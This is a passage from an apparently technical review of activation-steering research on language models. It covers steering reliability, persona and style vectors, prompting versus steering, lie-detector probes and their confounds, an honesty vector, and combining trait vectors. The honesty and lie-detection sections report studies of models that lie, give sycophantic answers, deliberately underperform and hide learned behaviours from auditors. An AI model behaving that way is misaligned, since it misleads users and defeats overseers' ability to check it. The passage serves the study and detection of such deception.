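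On the six most steerable behaviours, the average effect of steering was 2.12 to 3.15 logits, depending on the prompt type, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 8 to 23. Even so, steering made the intended answer less likely on 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of inputs. On the six least steerable behaviours, it did so on about half of the inputs, and its average effect was negative for some prompt types.

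Agreement between offsets predicted steering success when Braun compared behaviours, but not when he compared prompts for the same behaviour. Adding instructions or examples to the prompts made the offsets much more parallel. With an instruction and no final answer in the prompt, a vector from only ten pairs was nearly the same as the vector from the full set. But these vectors did not steer more reliably than the others. The likely reason is that every positive prompt contained one instruction and every negative prompt contained the opposite one, which adds the same large difference to every offset, whether or not that difference is useful for steering.

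Braun interprets the seven vectors as different linear approximations of one behaviour that the model represents nonlinearly. A simpler possibility is that they all contain the same effective component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a trait component of length 1, shared by all prompt types, and a component of length 2 that is specific to its prompt type and has no effect on the answer. If all these components are perpendicular, two such vectors have a cosine of only 1/5 but steer identically. The vectors might also produce the same behaviour through different surface features. One might favour agreeable replies and another the word "Yes", and each would raise the average by succeeding on different questions.

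The effects on individual inputs favour separate routes over a common core with harmless additions, because a common core would make all the vectors work on the same inputs. The average effects of different prompt types were closely correlated across behaviours, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual inputs were much more mixed. At that level, the effects of the vector from five examples alone correlated negatively with those of many other vectors.

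The routes may involve something as trivial as the answer letters. In the example with $t$ and $c$, two vectors with the same $t$ and opposite values of $c$ have the same average effect and a perfect negative correlation across inputs. Separating the results by letter would test this. A researcher could also average the seven vectors. If they share a component, averaging would preserve it and shrink whatever is specific to each prompt, so the average should be more reliable than the individual vectors.

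Braun points out that his test questions resembled the prompts containing only a question and its answer, which may have favoured vectors from those prompts over vectors from prompts with instructions or examples. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that a developer can make a hard-to-steer behaviour steerable by writing better training prompts.

### Persona vectors and writing style

Language models do much more than choose between A and B. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed a method for making vectors from free text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) describes the method's steps and applies it to 36 writing-style traits.

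A capable language model receives a description of the trait and writes instructions that encourage it, instructions that discourage it, and questions on unrelated subjects, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another language model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers keep the encouraged answers that score above 50 and the discouraged ones that score below 50. They average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, and the vector is the difference between the averages for the two groups.

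This avoids the answer-letter problem and bases the vector on the kind of text the model will later produce. Both groups of answers follow an instruction, so any signal for obeying the prompt should largely cancel, unlike in Han and colleagues' vectors. But the vector still contains every difference the instructions cause. If formal answers are also longer and more cautious, the "formal tone" vector will include length and caution.

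Subbiah and colleagues tested steering on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping the text coherent. Even with these settings, success varied greatly between traits. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten most successful traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and tweet style were among the ten least successful in both.

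These results suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect a response as a whole. The method adds the same vector at every token, which suits a formal tone better than a pattern that requires different words in different places. Rhyme, for instance, matters mostly at the ends of lines. Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations also fits these cases well, since capitals are an attribute of single words, while rhyme relates line endings and a conditional sentence relates two clauses. The distinction does not fit third-person narration, which was hard to steer although it is hardly more relational than a formal tone.

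### From short questions to emails and summaries

Subbiah and colleagues then used the same vectors and settings while the models wrote emails and summaries from source documents. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, but the style of a tweet became stronger in both.

Some of the gains and losses between the two settings may come from the judges. One judge rated answers to the short questions from 0 to 100, and a different judge rated the emails and summaries from −2 to 2. The new tasks also constrain the model more, since a summary has to follow its source. Rating both kinds of text with both judges would isolate the effect of the task. New vectors from emails and summaries would show how strongly steering can express each trait in those tasks, and whether the original vectors had an unsuitable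 direction or only needed a different strength.

Writing style is an attribute of text, so it should be an easy case for a vector that captures surface features. If a vector for second-person narration derived from short questions does not work reliably in an email, a developer has little reason to assume that a vector for a more complicated trait, such as honesty, will.

### Control and accuracy in summaries

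Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that steering can work well in summaries when the vector comes from suitable text. They tested 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each property they steered, they used 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property and varied the steering strength from −5 to 5.

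Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries in the intended direction. Toxicity rose only at high steering strengths, typically above 2, because the models had received safety training against it. At those strengths, the summaries often degenerated into loops of toxic words.

Under strong steering, models added invented facts that suited the vector to their summaries. Steering towards positive sentiment sometimes produced happy events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, the summaries became repetitive. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, which a model can change by choosing simpler words. Steering towards a pleasant trait can thus unintentionally make a model less truthful. Strong steering damaged larger models' summaries less.

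Steering rarely affected the other measured properties. The one exception was the toxicity vector, which also made summaries more negative, although the sentiment vector hardly changed toxicity. The cosine between two vectors is symmetric, so it could not have predicted this difference.

Braun and colleagues also tried steering only where it seemed necessary. At each token, they located the activation on the line between the average negative and positive examples, and they left it unchanged if it was already beyond the positive average. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened control.

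The final experiment compared steering with a plain request in the prompt. The table gives the average sentiment, from −1 to 1, of news summaries written by the smallest Llama model.

| Method | Towards negative | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Prompt that asks for the sentiment | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Steering at strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Steering at strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

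Steering could change the output more than prompting in this model, but prompting did almost no harm to text quality. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. Combining them gave the best balance between effect and text quality. In Gemma 3 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt changed sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one.

### Prompting and steering on 500 concepts

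Prompting did far better in a larger comparison. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested a range of methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measured how well each method detects a concept in text, and how well it makes the model include the concept in answers to ordinary instructions. For steering, a judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

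$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

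The difference of means detected concepts as well as any method but was much worse than prompting at producing them. The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the linear probe. A direction that detects a concept accurately may therefore be nearly useless for steering, which is consistent with the theory of reading and writing directions. High detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

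The steering score is a harmonic mean, so an answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. The low average of 0.239 could come from perfect answers 12 per cent of the time and zeros otherwise, so it does not mean that a typical answer contained a little of the concept.

The training data also put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model wrote the negative ones in response to different instructions. The vector therefore includes differences in authorship and subject that matched pairs would have removed. These differences can't fully explain the low score, since ReFT-r1 did much better with the same data. Many of the concepts were also narrow, because Wu and colleagues took them from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, which tend to describe individual words. Pushing every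 token the same way may work better for a broad concept like sentiment than for a narrow one like the Golden Gate Bridge.

Braun and colleagues similarly conclude that steering is good at broad properties such as style and sentiment but does not replace prompting for specific instructions. Both studies also found that larger models improved prompting more than steering. In AxBench, the average prompting score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller Gemma to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for difference-of-means steering stayed at 0.24. Today's leading assistants follow instructions much better than any of these models, so a well-written prompt is likely to be a strong competitor to steering. Steering remains of interest partly because prompts also have weaknesses. Subbiah and colleagues mention that models drift away from their instructions in long conversations and that users can circumvent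 those instructions.

### What multiple-choice tests and model judges can measure

Multiple-choice tests revealed anti-steerable inputs because they measure the exact effect on every question, with no judge to introduce errors. But a change in the logits need not change the answer. If steering raises the logit difference from −6 to −3, the model still gives the unwanted answer 95 per cent of the time when it chooses between the two. The share of anti-steerable inputs counts a harmless change of −0.01 the same as a serious one of −3. Because the tests usually have the same format as the training prompts, a good result may also depend on the answer letters or the word "Yes".

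Judges can evaluate whole answers, but they can also reward the wrong feature. In the persona-vector method, the same judge selects the training examples, guides the choice of steering strength and scores the result. If the judge scored enthusiasm as sycophancy, the researchers would build an enthusiasm vector, tune it to produce more enthusiasm and record a success in steering sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that their judge's ratings agreed well with people's for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but that does not show the judge is accurate for the 36 styles. Some of those styles don't need a judge, since a short program can count bullet points or capitals.

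To test an honesty vector, researchers have to find out separately what the model believes, because neither a program nor a judge that sees only the text can tell a lie from an honest statement.

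## Whether an honesty direction carries over to new kinds of dishonesty

Honesty is hard to test because a model's honest answers are mostly true and mostly sound frank, so ordinary examples don't show whether a vector has captured honesty, truth or a frank tone. A witness who says the getaway car was red, and believes it, is honest even if the car was blue. If she wrongly remembers a blue car and says it was red to mislead the police, her statement may be true even though she is trying to lie. She can sound frank in both cases.

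### Directions for true statements

Research in this area began with the truth of statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that a model's activations for simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, separate along a direction. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Japan", and Bürger and colleagues (2024) then explained the failure by proposing that truth takes up two dimensions.

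A simple model shows how a second dimension could cause the failure. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation is

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

The product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So $t_G$ represents truth, and $t_P$ represents little more than an association between two names. The difference of means is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If the two directions are perpendicular and $t_P$ is longer, a vector from affirmative statements scores false negated statements above true ones. Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$, much as balanced data removed the push towards affirming in the earlier example of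 belief and assertion.

Ying and colleagues tested how far truth directions carry over. They collected statements that are true or false by definition, observation or logic, statements about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. They also built two sets of lies. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B answered science questions, then answered them again after a user who claimed expertise suggested a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the second, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the prompt and counted as the lie.

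They scored linear probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is always backwards. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A perfect detector of literal truth would have scored 0 on the "dishonest person" set, where true statements count as lies, and a perfect detector of compliance would have scored 1. The probes therefore seem to respond to a mixture of literal truth and compliance, or to neither.

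A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. But the general direction may just be a sum of specific ones. Suppose four kinds of truth have four perpendicular directions of equal length. Their sum detects all four kinds, but its cosine with each direction is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. A step along the sum therefore moves an activation half as far in each direction as a step of the same length along that direction alone.

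This could help explain why the general direction worked poorly for steering. On 1,024 factual questions, steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along specific directions raised the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. If the general direction were only a sum of useful directions, its effect should be weak rather than harmful. Ying and colleagues suggest that it also contained variation related to sycophancy. Both effects are tiny, changing the odds by about 5 and 7 per cent, and factual questions measure accuracy rather than honesty.

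Training a model as an assistant may make transfer harder. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Developers therefore have less reason to expect a vector from factual statements to make an assistant less sycophantic.

### Lie detectors and surface features

Transfer between topics can be weak evidence that a probe detects dishonesty in general. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for a small Qwen model, trained on lies about one subject, perfectly detected lies about others. The subjects were geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

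In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected much more varied lies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, made-up reasoning and deliberate underperformance. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Fine-tuning can learn nonlinear patterns, so the failure is not simply a limit of linear directions.

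Hopkins and colleagues report that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. In their best example, transfer was from a model denying an ability in one task to a model deliberately playing chess badly. These lies are alike on the surface, but they also share a relation, since both misrepresent what the model can do, so the detector may have learned something real about one kind of lie.

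von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified a more specific confound. They asked Llama-3.3-70B questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies established facts. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, although one could reasonably call it acting.

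Each answer first appeared under the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both answers under the character's prompt. A separate test paired a correct answer that broke the prompt's instructions with a wrong answer that followed them. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

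| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
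| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes come from earlier work, and all of them ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths almost every time. The last probe, a new one by von Klinski and colleagues, was trained on data that included questions the prompt ordered the model to get wrong, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 under the character's prompt is evidence of transfer, because its training data included no characters. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for confounds, but only 0.171 under the character's prompt.

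### An honesty vector from 50 scenarios

The best evidence that one honesty vector can work in many settings comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model must report on its own conduct. For example, the prompt states that the model missed a security flaw while reviewing code, and the affected user asks about the review. Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

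Llama-3.3-70B answered both versions. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to separate honest from dishonest answers. The classifier gives a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$. A token with activation $h$ has the reading $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$, which counts as honest above $m$ and dishonest below it. On Llama, the direction was close to the difference of means (average cosine 0.94).

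Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of using this direction. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two methods change only the tokens with $\rho < m$. Target steering moves each of them to a fixed reading,

$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v, \qquad s = \mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+,$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings for honest answers. Mirror steering moves a token further the more dishonest it looks:

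$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v.$$

Unlike uniform steering, these two methods can treat a lie and a sincere statement differently, but only if the classifier puts them on different sides of the boundary.

The chosen settings moved the activations a long way. With $\alpha = 36$, the target on Llama lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer, though that standard deviation was measured on averaged answers, which vary less than single tokens. With $\alpha = 4$, mirror steering moved a token from the dishonest side of the boundary to a point seven times as far from it on the honest side. The researchers tested every layer and chose to steer at layer 26 of 80.

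### Results on Llama and Qwen

Herbster and colleagues first tested the vector on 112 new scenarios of the same kind, where the prompt told the model to deflect. They then applied the same vector in four less familiar settings.

The first was MASK, a test that separates lying from error. It records a model's stated belief, then pressures the model to contradict that belief and checks whether it does. A model can therefore be mistaken and still count as honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

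The second test was Among Us, a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players. The researchers steered only the two impostors. The third was AuditBench, where an investigating agent tries to discover a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. For the fourth, they fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They then used MASK again to test it.

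| Measure on Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty when told to deflect (0 to 100) | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Crewmate wins in Among Us | 49% | – | 95% | 80% |
| Hidden behaviours found in AuditBench | 0.42–0.44 | – | 0.83–0.91 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Honest answers on MASK after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | – | 79.4% | 74.6% |
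| General knowledge (MMLU, per cent correct) | 82.2 | about 69 | 65.8 | 78.9 |

The AuditBench range combines results for target and mirror steering across two groups of models. On MASK, uniform steering did about as well as the selective methods, so the gain there does not depend on leaving honest-looking tokens unsteered.

Target steering gave the highest honesty scores, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by 16 points (last row). Herbster and colleagues found that ordinary text, such as exam questions, often fell near or below the honesty boundary on Llama, so target steering moved many tokens that had nothing to do with dishonesty. Mirror steering moves tokens near the boundary very little, and it lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points.

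This loss matters for Among Us because an impostor can lose by playing badly as well as by confessing. Herbster and colleagues attribute the crewmates' wins to honesty because selective steering caused no measurable loss of capability. But they did measure a loss on MMLU under target steering, so some of the rise to 95 per cent may be due to poor play. The 80 per cent for mirror steering is better evidence for their explanation. A further control would be to steer the impostors with an unrelated vector that reduces their general ability by the same amount.

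The replication on Qwen3.6-27B largely removes the concern about damage. Honest answers on MASK rose from 63.2 per cent to 78.8 with uniform steering, 78.4 with target steering and 76.0 with mirror steering. Target steering lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, so a general loss of ability can hardly explain its gain in honesty. Crewmates also won much more often when the researchers steered Qwen's impostors. The replication did not cover AuditBench or the harmful fine-tuning.

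On MASK, Llama's gains were largest when it had to report facts that it knew or that the prompt supplied, and smaller in scenarios such as those about statistics. A model can avoid lying by saying nothing definite, so it would be useful to know how many of the remaining answers were true and how many were evasive.

After the harmful fine-tuning, steering raised honesty well above its original level of 56.3 per cent, but repaired other behaviour less well. The fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and steering lowered it only to 24.2 per cent with the target method and 20.8 per cent with the mirror method. A vector for good behaviour in general should have improved both measures to a similar degree, so the result suggests this vector is more specific to honesty.

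The vector came from Llama before the fine-tuning and still works afterwards, which is what a developer needs to know. Herbster and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but it may have, because quite different vectors can have similar effects. Comparing the old vector with one made from the fine-tuned model would test their inference.

### Weaker results in other studies

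Other researchers have had less success with honesty steering. In November 2025, Anthropic published Wang, Treutlein and colleagues' comparison of ways to make deliberately dishonest models tell the truth. According to Herbster and colleagues, steering had only a weak effect in that study and fine-tuning did better. A summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27 to 65 per cent. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that the best result came from a prompt that asked the model to answer through a specially marked honest channel. Prompting had also beaten steering for ordinary concepts in AxBench.

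Herbster and colleagues report that their vector reduced dishonesty on MASK by 60 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Wang and colleagues. They attribute much of the gap to better contrastive examples and a more careful choice of layer. Their results support part of this, since even uniform steering worked well with their vector. But they did not test these factors separately, for example by using the earlier study's vector at their best layer or their own vector at the earlier study's layer.

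AuditBench offers a closer comparison because it already included an honesty-steering tool. With that tool, the investigator found 35% to 39% of the hidden behaviours in the same models, slightly fewer than without steering. With the new vector, it found more than twice as many. But the two tools applied their vectors differently, so this comparison still can't show how much of the improvement came from the training examples.

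Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied dishonesty that came from developers' own training of their models rather than from an experiment. They asked Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they evidently had the knowledge.

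The researchers tried two honesty vectors. The first came from a single pair of answers, in which the model either admitted or denied an intention to deceive, and the second came from data unrelated to censorship. The two performed about equally well, but the most reliable techniques were letting the model continue plain text without the usual chat format, showing it truthful answers to other questions, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty.

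The choice of layer does not obviously explain this result. Casademunt and colleagues tried layers at 50 and 75 per cent of the model's depth. Herbster and colleagues' best layer was about a third of the way through Llama, which that search would have missed, but halfway through Qwen3.6, though the older Qwen3 models may differ. Nobody has yet reported whether the vector from the 50 scenarios works on censored topics. That would be a good test because the models are not told to lie and have no misconduct to confess.

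When an honesty direction fails on a model trained to lie, the failure is also hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that many such models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed a model's belief, its false answer is sincere, and a perfect honesty vector should not change it.

### Admission, instructions and roles

In all 50 training scenarios, the model had done something wrong, so the honest answer always admitted it. A vector for admitting fault would have separated the honest answers from the dishonest ones just as well as a vector for honesty. It would also help in AuditBench, where the model has a behaviour to confess, and in Among Us, where an impostor has an identity to reveal.

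Two results count against this explanation. The gains on MASK were largest for questions about known facts, which need not involve any fault. Steering also helped AuditBench investigators, who have to identify the particular behaviour a model is hiding. A model that confessed to everything would not help them, so steering must have made the model reveal accurate information. But neither result shows how the vector would affect a model that has done nothing wrong. To test this, a researcher could tell a model that its code review had found every flaw, then have the user accuse it of missing one. The model should deny the accusation if the vector promotes honesty, but confess falsely if the vector promotes admission.

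Confidentiality raises a similar problem. Herbster and colleagues counted omissions as dishonest, which is reasonable when a user asks about a failure that affects them. But an honest assistant can also keep a secret, for instance by saying it cannot discuss another patient's records. A vector that promotes disclosure would make the assistant reveal those records. Testing the vector on cases with legitimate secrets would show whether it distinguishes withholding from deceiving, which developers would need to know before leaving it on.

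The vector might also work by weakening the instruction to deceive. As with persona vectors, obedience in general should largely cancel out, but the difference between "report truthfully" and "deflect" remains. The results of steering different tokens fit this explanation. When Herbster and colleagues steered only Llama's answer, target steering raised honesty from 24 to 42, compared with 77 when they also steered the prompt. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on changing how the model processed the prompt, which contained the instruction. Qwen showed the same pattern, and Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens its influence before the answer begins.

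This explanation could account for much of the gain on MASK, where the prompt pressures the model to lie. It fits AuditBench less well, because the concealment there comes from training, not the prompt. Reporting results for all four settings with steering applied only to the answer would show how much of the transfer remains.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested more directly whether vectors carry over between lies the model is told to tell and lies the prompt only gives it a reason to tell. Another model rated how deceptive Llama-3.1-70B's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings when Luikham subtracted each deception vector.

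| Kind of deception | No steering | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |

Both vectors reduced both kinds of deception. Because spontaneous fabrication was rare, Luikham also separately analysed the cases where the unsteered model had fabricated something. The instructed vector made 97 per cent of these answers honest, and the spontaneous vector 86 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 cases out of only 29, so the exact figures are uncertain. Random vectors also made 35 per cent of the answers honest, so many of the fabrications were easy to disrupt.

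Luikham's experiment is better evidence that the steering effects carry over than that one direction produces them. Luikham interprets a cosine of about 0.5 between the instructed and spontaneous directions as evidence of a shared component, but that cosine comes from activations during the answer, while the vectors that steered best came from the last token of the prompt. Luikham gives figures for only one layer, just above the steered layers. At that layer, the instructed and spontaneous directions from the last prompt token were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission.

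A newsletter article by Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, reports that a difference-of-means vector built from examples of uninstructed deception overrode an explicit instruction to keep lying. Since those examples contained no order to deceive, the vector cannot simply represent whether one is present.

Steering might also make a model drop a role and answer as its usual assistant self, which developers have trained to be honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that prompting a censored model to write the lines of an "Unbiased AI" was very effective at eliciting the truth, so a change of character can make a model more truthful. MASK often gives the model a role, such as a company's spokesperson, and an impostor in Among Us is also playing a role. However, the two versions of each training scenario shared the same role, so its effect should have cancelled out. To check, a researcher could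 steer a model while it writes dialogue for a villain in a story, where the user knows that the lines are fiction. An honesty vector should still let the villain lie to the other characters, while a vector for leaving a role would make the model stop writing as the villain.

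## What happens when trait vectors are combined

Developers rarely want to change only one trait. They may want an assistant that is honest, kind and concise, and the simplest way to get one would be to add together the steering vectors for those traits. The result is easy to predict only if the vectors don't interfere with one another.

### What additivity predicts

Let $S(v)$ be a model's average score for some trait when a researcher adds the vector $v$, and let $S(0)$ be its score without steering. The effect of the vector is $E(v) = S(v) - S(0)$. Additivity is the claim that

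$$E(u+v) = E(u) + E(v).$$

The claim also applies to side effects. If an honesty vector lowers warmth by 5 points and a conciseness vector lowers it by 3, applying both should lower it by 8.

At low strengths, almost any smooth system is additive. If a researcher adds $u$ at strength $\alpha$ and $v$ at strength $\beta$, calculus gives

$$E(\alpha u + \beta v) \approx E(\alpha u) + E(\beta v) + \alpha\beta\,u^\top H v,$$

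where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. The last term is the interaction. Doubling both strengths roughly doubles the separate effects but quadruples the interaction. Additive results at low strength are therefore weak evidence that a model keeps two traits separate, and a failure at high strength doesn't show that the vectors would also interfere at lower ones.

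When a score has a maximum, the effects of two vectors can add inside the model without adding in the score. For example, if each vector alone raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.88, adding both increases to 0.50 would give an impossible probability of 1.26. If the logits add perfectly, the combined probability is 0.98.

### Inventive and nervous

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of additive traits. The researchers used the persona-vector method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension. They then added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" and also measured carelessness, which neither vector targets. The predicted row in the table is derived from the three rows above it.

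| Vectors added, at strength 1 | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, predicted | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, observed | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The observed carelessness score equals the prediction, and both target traits come within a point of theirs. Feng and colleagues conclude that side effects add up, but carelessness was an easy test because the inventive vector contributed only 0.7 points. Without it, the prediction would have been 10.5, and that 0.7-point difference is smaller than the margins of error they report for similar scores (about 1 to 1.5 points). A harder test would combine two vectors that both raise carelessness noticeably. "Nervous" and "outgoing" are good candidates, since their cosines with "careless" are 0.60 and 0.64.

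These cosines also show that the ten vectors are far from perpendicular. The cosine between "calm" and "dependable" is 0.75, which Feng and colleagues attribute to stereotypes in the training text. But the overlap between two vectors does not reliably predict the size of a side effect. The careless vector raised carelessness by 81 points, while the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. The nervous vector would have raised it by about 49 points if it were as long as the careless vector and its effect were proportional to the overlap.

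In another experiment, the researchers kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. The extraversion score never moved by more than 1.2 points, which they present as evidence that the two traits are independent. The agreeableness scores support this less well. Subtracting the compassionate vector alone lowered agreeableness from 90.8 to 71.8, but subtracting it with the outgoing vector also present lowered it only from 91.0 to 85.3. If the effects were additive, the score would have fallen to about 72. The outgoing vector hardly changed agreeableness by itself, but it seems to have cancelled 70 per cent of the compassionate vector's effect. The two sets of scores come from separate experiments in the same paper, so a difference in procedure could be responsible. If the comparison is fair, this is a larger departure from additivity than any in the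 table.

### All pairs of 19 traits

Feng and colleagues chose a few combinations. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, including sycophancy, sarcasm, optimism and the Big Five. They compared each trait's score under combined steering with its highest score under steering alone, and sorted the pairs into three outcomes:

- **Constructive:** both traits scored at least 50 out of 100, and neither fell by more than 20 points.
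- **Dominant:** one trait scored at least 50, while the other fell by more than 20 points.
- **Destructive:** both traits fell by more than 20 points.

The outcome of combining trait vectors depended on whether the model already showed the traits by default. Zeng and colleagues counted a trait as default if the model scored at least 70 on it without steering and steering raised the score by at most 10 points.

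| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shown by default | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One shown by default | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Neither shown by default | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | 86 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that default traits act as anchors that prevent a combination from collapsing. But this conclusion depends on only three default traits out of 19. Adding a vector for a trait the model already shows also changes its behaviour very little. Steering with a pair that includes one default trait is therefore close to steering with a single vector, so we would expect fewer failures.

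In most pairs labeled "constructive", both traits were present only to a moderate degree. The label requires each trait to score at least 50, so the two scores must total at least 100, and the average total was only 106. The categories also overlap, since two traits that both fall from 90 to 60 meet the definitions of both "dominant" and "destructive".

Some of the destructive outcomes may occur simply because the combined steering is too strong. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at strength 2.5, the highest strength they had used for one vector. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of $c$, their sum is $\sqrt{2+2c}$ times as long as either. The average cosine in destructive pairs was 0.24, so the typical sum was about 1.57 times as long as one vector, equivalent to a single vector at strength 3.9. Steering this strongly may garble the text, and a judge would then give low scores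 for both traits.

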